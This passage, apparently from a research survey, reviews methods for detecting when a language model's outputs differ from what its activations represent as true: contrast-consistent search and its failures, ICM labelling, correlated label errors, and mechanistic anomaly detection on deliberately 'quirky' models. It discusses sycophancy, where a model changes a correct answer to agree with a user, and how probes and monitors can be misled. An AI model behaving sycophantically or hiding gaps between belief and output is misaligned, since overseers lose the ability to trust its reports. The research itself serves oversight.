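Burns and colleagues tested CCS with models that are now very old, on ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. More than half of the total gain over the models' own answers came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. On RoBERTa, CCS was slightly less accurate than the model's own answers.

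They also tried to create a gap between what a model represents and what it outputs, by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This reduced the UnifiedQA model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may not have been imitating the wrong answers, because starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have lowered its accuracy instead.

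CCS works only if the model can assess whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when this happens.

Their datasets also had equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance, and questions whether it is truly unsupervised. Normalisation may be one reason. Suppose true statements lie at +1 along the truth direction and false ones at −1. If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, the "Yes" texts average 0 and normalisation doesn't move them. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the average is 0.8, so normalisation moves the true "Yes" texts to 0.2 and the false "No" texts to −0.2. The gap between the two texts then shrinks from 2 to 0.4 for those 90%. A researcher without the answers can't check the balance, but could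 create it by negating a random half of the questions.

### Why other features satisfy the same loss

A probe for an irrelevant feature can have a lower loss than a fairly good truth probe, although Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to produce a low loss. If the first probe outputs 0.99 for one text in a pair and 0.01 for the other, its loss is 0² + 0.01² = 0.0001, far below the 0.05 in the earlier example.

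Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove two theorems about this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). In the first, they show that any way of sorting the questions into two groups corresponds to a probe with the lowest possible loss. For example, let h(q) be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. The probe that outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. It answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words.

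The second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. It uses a corrected confidence loss,

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

because the original one favours low probabilities for no good reason. Take any probe p and any set of answers g. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, replace both of its outputs with 1 minus their value. The new probe gives the answers in g and has the same loss as the old one. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the corrected loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in both cases. So for any probe that gives the right answers, there is another with an equal loss that gives any wrong answers one cares to choose.

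The theorems do not show that training would find these probes. CCS normally uses a linear probe, and the activations may contain no direction that tracks whether a question has an even number of words. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that none of these guarantees a probe that tracks truth, so they ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

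### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind language model, using positive and negative film reviews. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each setting. They also tried a simpler method that subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most.

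In one experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Both methods had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The principal component instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

Another experiment used a more realistic distraction, a prompt that described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. CCS and the principal component predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

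Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probe, which appears to read someone else's belief, may only detect whether two words match. The text says what Alice thinks and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probe may just be comparing the word for Alice's opinion with the last word.

They also tried a version in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic, getting them right except when they were about a company, and explained that Alice disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while the simpler method mostly predicted the correct answer.

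### How a shared word misleads the probe

The "Banana" result is puzzling at first because both texts in a pair end with the same random word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would output something like 0.99 for both texts, giving a loss of 0.98² + 0.99² ≈ 1.94, so training should avoid such a probe.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains that a model may also represent combinations of features. For example, the activation along one direction could be +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so their values are always opposite, as CCS requires, and the value for the "positive" text shows which word it is. Ordinary normalisation does not remove this pattern, because the values for the "positive" texts already average 0 when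 half of them contain each word.

Cluster normalisation is meant to remove such features before training. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This should cancel the information about truth, since one text is true and the other false, but keep what the texts have in common.
2. Group pairs with similar averages, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group.

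In the example, the distraction has the value +1 for every "positive" text in the "Banana" group, so subtracting the group's average reduces it to 0. The truth signal remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

The table shows accuracy on the reviews for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
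| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons. The original problem was somewhat milder here than in Chinchilla. Alice's opinion disrupted most of the CCS probes, but only a few learned to predict it. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment about companies in any of the three models they tried.

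Cluster normalisation did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, it scored 0.65 and 0.76. A probe trained on the correct answers scored 0.81 with either prompt, so the information seems to have been equally available in both cases, and the wording affected only the label-free method.

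### The contribution of the contrast pairs

The consistency rule was the original reason to expect CCS to find truth, but it seems to contribute little. In the original tests, the first principal component, which ignores the rule, scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, concludes that almost all of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. This makes sense because the two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false. Once normalisation removes the effect of "Yes" and "No", truth is often the largest difference left.

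Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this more directly in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by training probes on Llama-2-7b using only one part of the loss. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 random starting points.

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
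| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence loss alone did nearly as well as the full loss, while the consistency loss alone did much worse. Activations barely vary along many directions, and a probe that uses one of these will output about 0.5 for everything. Its two outputs add up to 1, which satisfies the consistency loss even though they carry no information about the question. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, and truth often happens to lie along one of these.

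Schouten and Bloem therefore look for a direction v, of length 1, that gives the largest value of

S(v) = −2 Σ (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻),

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the normalised activations and the sum runs over all pairs. The score is high when the two texts lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. A pair at 3 and −3 adds 18, while a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 adds only 0.02, although both are perfectly consistent. Standard linear algebra finds the best direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It also finds the second-best direction, the third-best and so on, with a score for each. Several high scores warn the researcher that truth may not be the only thing that differs between the texts.

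This happened with COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. The best direction predicted the correct answers with only 53% accuracy. When Schouten and Bloem read the most extreme examples, they found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. For a host who served dinner, it put the guests being gracious at one end and the guests going hungry at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy. Nobody had planted this distraction, so the problem also occurs outside artificial prompts. Schouten and Bloem could identify two candidates from the scores, but they had to read the examples and check the labels to tell which was which.

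### Whether truth directions carry over to new questions

A truth direction is useful for diagnosis only if it still works on questions whose answers nobody knows. The only way to test this is to train a probe on one kind of question and try it on another kind with known answers. Most recent studies train these probes with labels, which should make the task easier than it is for CCS.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports some of the more encouraging results, finding that more capable models were more consistent in how they represented truth when a statement was negated, and that the probes generalised well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes that generalisation as strong for simple logical changes but weaker for general knowledge tests, and investigates whether difficulty was the reason.

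Researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On affirmative statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements could easily choose a layer where the probe detects something other than truth.

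Transfer to harder statements was a more lasting problem. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Asking the model whether the statement was correct changed the directions and improved some transfers, but did not solve the problem with harder tasks. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the decline.

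Unrelated text before a statement can also affect a probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed other sentences before the statement a probe was scoring. For probes trained on statements without such context, an irrelevant sentence often moved the output about as much as a relevant one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they failed on sycophancy, which is the kind of failure that a gap between belief and output should reveal. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science question and then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The probes' AUROC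 there was about 0.55, barely above chance.

Post-training may be partly responsible. In the base version of the same model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on one kind of example may not find the general ones. But finding a general direction this way required labelled examples of the failure itself, which a researcher won't have for a failure nobody has noticed yet.

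These models are much less capable than the best models of 2026, and Poulis and colleagues did not test any reasoning models. More capable models may represent truth more consistently, but this evidence does not show how well a direction learned from simple facts would carry over to a research plan.

### Truth, belief and opinion

An accurate probe might be detecting what is true, what the model believes is true, or what some person would say. These three usually match on the questions researchers use for testing. The table gives four invented cases in which someone asks whether a statement is correct.

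| Statement | Correct answer | Model's belief | What a person would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "This code works" (the model represents the bug) | No | No | Yes |
| "This code works" (the model has missed the bug) | No | Yes | Yes |
| "This code works" (only the person sees the bug) | No | Yes | No |

A thousand statements like the first would not show which of the three a probe reads. Reading the model's belief would help most in the second case, where a probe for human opinion would be misleading. The second case also separates the direct translator from the human simulator in the diamond thought experiment.

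A probe has access only to the model's activations, so it cannot detect truth independently of the model. If the model has missed a bug, its activations may contain nothing that contradicts its answer. Comparing the probe's result with the model's output can therefore reveal when the model outputs something other than what it represents as true, but not when what it represents as true is false.

More consistency rules would not separate the model's beliefs from a person's opinions, because those opinions can also be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what those people and groups write. A researcher could look for questions where popular opinion is known to be wrong but the model answers correctly. A probe that matches the model's answers on these questions is less likely to be reading popular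 opinion, though it might still be reading expert opinion.

Researchers can also test the distinction between truth and expectation. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instruction, and labelled those true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. This suggests that the activations still tracked literal truth to some extent, because a probe that learned literal truth from reversed labels would give reversed answers.

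### From a belief to the component responsible

Even if the probe does read the model's belief, a disagreement between that belief and the output doesn't identify the component that caused the output. Later layers may not use the information that the probe reads.

Reading the belief at several points in the model can narrow the search for the source of a failure. UnifiedQA has encoder layers that process the question and decoder layers that write the answer. When Burns and colleagues added the wrongly answered questions, CCS stayed accurate in the encoder, but its accuracy in the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, close to that of the model's own answers. The useful information apparently became weaker or harder to read somewhere between the encoder and the decoder. Identifying the component responsible would require an intervention.

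One intervention is to change the belief and see whether the answer changes too. The researcher replaces the activation's component along the truth direction with a value typical of statements at the other end of that direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did something similar for features, but used the average as the replacement. The researcher then measures the change in logit(Yes) − logit(No) and compares it with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. If only the truth direction has a substantial effect, the answer depends on it.

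Schouten and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of related statements, such as one about New York being in the northern hemisphere followed by one about when its days are shortest. Moving the first statement along the truth direction changed the probability of the second in the expected way, by up to about ten percentage points. But they measured that probability with a probe along the same direction, so the experiment is evidence that later assessments of truth depend on earlier ones. It doesn't show that the model's answer depends on either.

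Ying and colleagues measured how steering along truth directions affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 1,024 factual questions. They recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of example helped slightly, with an average change of +0.05, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction made things slightly worse (−0.07). Steering had almost no effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. A direction that is good for reading truth across many subjects can therefore be of little use for correcting mistakes.

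If changing the belief has no effect on the answer, the researcher has to look for the components that produce the answer in spite of it. Here the probe can supply the direction that label-free quantities such as KL divergence lack. The measured quantity becomes

m = logit(the probe's answer) − logit(the model's answer),

and the researcher ablates or patches components to see which changes raise m. In the code example, this would find components that push the model towards approving code that its activations represent as faulty. But if the probe reads the opinion of a person who has missed the bug, its answer will be "Yes". When the model correctly answers "No", the same procedure would then blame the components that detected the bug.

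## Generating substitute labels for hard questions

When researchers don't know the answers to a set of questions, they can have a model label them and treat each label as correct. As with a truth probe's answers, they then look for components that push the model they are diagnosing away from the label on questions where its answer differs. The labels could also come from a method that labels many questions together, or from a model that people have trained on easier questions. The result depends on how accurate the labels are and, even more, on which ones are wrong.

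### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained as an assistant. The researcher supplies unlabelled claims, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, and ICM marks each one true or false.

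The first part of its score is mutual predictability,

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. To calculate one term, the researcher puts the other claims and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, it can predict each one from the rest. It can't do this with random labels.

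Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so ICM subtracts a penalty I(D), the number of contradictions between labels. Two different answers to one problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

with α usually between 20 and 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Of these, the one that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable to the model, because the model has learned what "harmless" means. CCS has no such way to determine which end of its direction means true.

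With thousands of claims there are far too many labellings to try, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two claims involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
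4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

The last step lets the search escape a poor early pattern. It accepts a fall of 5 about 61% of the time at the start, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and tested them on new questions. The table gives their accuracy, with CCS for comparison.

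| Task | Reference or human labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The last task is the closest to a question that people cannot answer. Five annotators scored only about 60% on it, so human labels would have been much worse than the model's own.

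The same pretrained models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks when asked about one claim at a time. They often gave wrong answers to individual questions that they could label correctly alongside others. ICM labels can expose these failures because the model has the relevant ability but doesn't use it.

ICM cannot find a concept that the model does not already connect with the question. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM's labels were no better than guesses. The same problem would arise if ICM had to label research plans according to one laboratory's unstated priorities.

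### Why coherent labels might be accurate

Labels can fit together without being true. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why searching for coherence nevertheless tends to raise accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, … as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM uses a close variant that conditions each label on all the others, and debate between two copies of a model is a special case with two questions. The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code built from the model's predictions, so coherent answers are the ones that the model can compress.

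Learning theory has long linked compression to accuracy. If a short description fits a random sample of known answers, it probably fits the unknown ones too, because there are few short descriptions and a wrong one is unlikely to fit by luck. Suppose the true answers take B bits, and a researcher who knows N of them picks the answers with the best balance between fitting those N and being compressible. With probability at least 1 − δ, their accuracy on the whole set is at least

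1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this guarantees about 80% accuracy if the true answers take 100 bits to encode, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the model already predicts the true answers well.

The N known answers have to be a random sample from the same set of questions, but nobody has such a sample for questions beyond human ability. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining data takes its place, and they offer a heuristic argument for this.

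Their main theorem shows that, among models used as the source of the code, the one whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy. This is a reason to use a pretrained model. But the theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits. For a 100-bit set of answers, δ would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the result concerns extremely unlikely outcomes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the best worst-case bound may not give the best results in ordinary cases. They also assume that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's predictions, which is only roughly true of language models.

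In one of their own examples, the most coherent answers are not the most accurate. A model gives a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, but mustard is right for the burger 35% of the time and mayonnaise only 30%. The mayonnaise pair therefore gets fewer individual questions right on average, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

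Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to school maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. It averaged 45.9% across the runs' best rounds, so much of the gain had disappeared by the end. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but a researcher without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

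They answer the worry about coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, by arguing that these score badly because they conflict with most of what a model learned in pretraining. That seems right for claims that contradict well-documented facts, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that runs through the training data. They leave open whether coherence is enough to identify the truth.

### Training on questions people can mark

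In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model or a probe on questions whose answers people can check reliably, then use it to label questions that are too hard for people to check.

In early work, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions as well as models trained on hard ones (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*). *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to evaluation by training an evaluator on maths problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then using its scores to train a model that also had to solve levels 4 and 5. This could work better than training directly on answers from all five levels.

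Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions from six benchmarks, sorted the questions into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

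They also found that questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. The strongest correlation between the two kinds of difficulty was 0.56, for the length of answers to maths problems, and most were close to zero. Their results are therefore a serious warning about questions at the limit of a model's ability, but less so about questions that only people find hard. For those, a model might need only a few easy examples to show it what the task is.

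### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests of both approaches were too easy. In those tests, truth was usually the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had a definite answer that the model could give. Real problems often lack these properties, so the researchers built datasets that each lacked one of them.

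The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The label-free methods included CCS, the first principal component, and bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and those labels are added to the prompt for the next round of labeling. Bootstrapped prompting replaced ICM because it needs much less compute and had earlier produced labels of similar accuracy. For easy-to-hard generalization, a probe was trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

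**Prominent but irrelevant features.** The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem, and the researchers altered the prompt or one solution at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a professor agreed with one solution's answer. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The professor resembles Alice in the earlier CCS experiments, but here the problem also affected prompting and the easy-to-hard probe.

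A second dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all still did when it asked about correctness. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. A researcher who used these answers as labels to look for the source of factual errors could instead find the components that represent political leaning.

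**Imbalanced data.** Someone training a detector for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was not trained on these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

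Even these scores may be inflated. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score fairly well by recognising that model's style.

On maths solutions, CCS and the principal component did worse than with balanced data when every training example was correct, as expected. When every example was wrong, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

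**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give the solutions high or low scores and the opinions scores in between. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where the denominator treats the two kinds of claim as equally common. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have identical distributions, and close to 100% if the opinions cluster in the middle. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two sets have the same average, 60% means that the scores for opinions are still about 82% as spread out as those for maths. A researcher who discarded the least confident labels would keep many that have no correct answer behind them.

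Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble that combined the scores of up to 256 random directions or principal components, in the hope that one of them tracks truth. One version flips any direction that disagrees with the majority. Another gives more weight to directions that do well on the easy number statements, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on those statements counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. The second was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labelled statements.

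Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that classified by factual correctness instead of political leaning when instructed to. But the weighted ensemble poorly separated right from wrong maths solutions in the mixed dataset. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably reduce the professor's influence.

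These results also relied partly on correct answers. The researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems, and read each label-free probe in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. Without answers, they could not have made either choice, and a failure would have been hard to notice.

### How label errors distort a diagnosis

Labels that are right 80% of the time could greatly help diagnosis or mislead it. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. In all 20, one attention head pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and ablating that head raises the correct answer's logit by 1 relative to the wrong answer's.

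If the labels are wrong at random, they will be right for about 16 of the 20 failures and wrong for 4. As with randomly mislabelled pairs of responses, these errors only shrink the average effect, here to (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6 of its original size.

Now suppose the labels come from the same model and repeat 16 of its 20 mistakes. They are still 80% accurate overall, but they are right for only 4 of the 20 failures. The average effect is then (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6, so the head that caused every failure appears to help.

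| | Random label errors | Repeated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Failures where the label contradicts the model | 16 | 4 |
| Correct answers that the label contradicts | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement between the labels and the model | 68% | 92% |
| Head's average effect on the 20 failures | 0.6 | −0.6 |

In practice, the researcher doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong and would examine only the answers that disagree with the labels. This avoids the reversed sign on the 16 hidden failures because it leaves them out of the analysis. If one head causes those 16 and a different head causes the other 4, the researcher will find only the second head. The researcher might even be reassured by the higher agreement between the labels and the model.

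If the labels repeat a fraction r of the model's mistakes, the average effect measured on its failures is 1 − 2r times the true effect. This factor doesn't depend on the labels' overall accuracy, so label errors correlated with the model's do more harm than the same number of random ones.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM makes correlated errors. They compared its labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the ICM labels always gave better results. They suspect this is because ICM labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. This closeness makes the errors less harmful in training, but it is a disadvantage in diagnosis because the model is likely to make the same errors.

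### Errors that different models share

A researcher could take the labels from a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much this helps with rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. This is an improvement, but a modest one. When n answers have errors with an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

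n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For 30 answers from different models, that comes to 1.65.

Better models do not seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard with four answer choices, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities.

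The pattern persists in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three companies. The average was 0.44 across six leading models but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, which makes small models look like the ideal source of labels.

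But small models also make many more mistakes. On the same comparisons, they were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the six leading models. These averages imply roughly the following for a leading model that gets 110 of 1,000 comparisons wrong.

| Source of labels | Failures found | Failures hidden | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| A small open model | 62 | 48 | 292 |

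The small model finds slightly more failures but raises so many false alarms that the real failures are hard to pick out. If a head caused all 110 failures with a true effect of 1, its average measured effect on them would be about 0 with the first set of labels and 0.13 with the second, so neither set would be much use on its own.

Voting among models does not correct errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models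 predicted. A few of these failures could be mistakes in the answer key, but no vote among the models could correct the rest.

Models' forecasting errors also appear to be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two perfect forecasters with the same evidence would give the same probabilities and so have the same errors.

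A researcher may be able to choose a suitable second model without knowing any answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Pairs with less similar text by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The chance-adjusted score for shared errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship was fairly weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning), so the measure could help a researcher choose between candidates but could not show that any of them was independent enough.

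Checking how often two models make the same mistake requires some questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which a researcher can use for this check before relying on either model to label the remaining questions.

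## Comparing a suspect answer with trusted cases

Researchers can also use a small set of trusted examples without a second model, a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. They record what happens inside the model as it handles these examples, then look for new answers that it produced in a different way. They need to know that the model behaved properly on the trusted examples, but not whether the new answers are correct.

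### The normal reason for an answer

The idea comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which returns to the diamond in the vault. Suppose that in every trusted scene the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. The usual explanation for the image might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new scene, a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but the usual explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

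This approach looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange question in its usual way or an ordinary-looking question in a new way.

ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and made finding one a central aim of its research. Experiments have used simpler stand-ins, mostly statistics of a model's activations.

### Quirky models

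Testing a detector requires a model that answers in two ways and a record of which way it answered each time. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight small language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob.

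| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Add one to the first digit of the true total |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36. EleutherAI, the research group that created the models, notes that Bob always uses the same fallible method, which sometimes gives the right answer. His rule correctly puts Paris in the northern hemisphere but mistakenly puts New York in the southern.

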